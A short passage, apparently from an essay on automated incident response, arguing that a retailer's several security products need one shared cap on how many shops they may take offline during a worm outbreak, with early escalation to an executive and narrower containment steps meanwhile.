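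A cap on repeated actions prevents this only if it counts the shops affected by all the security products together. If the retailer's endpoint agent, identity provider and firewall keep separate counts, one could isolate the servers of four shops, another could disable the staff accounts in four more, and the third could block the payment service in another four. Twelve shops would then be unable to trade, although no product had exceeded its cap of four. The retailer needs one shared count of shops still able to trade, with a minimum of, say, 36.

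An action that would close a fifth shop is then an organisation-wide decision, even if it targets a single server. The software should call the executive when the second shop closes, because if it waits until the fifth is at stake, the worm will keep spreading until someone answers. In the meantime, it can still take narrower steps within its permission, such as blocking connections between the shops' servers while leaving the tills connected to the payment service.
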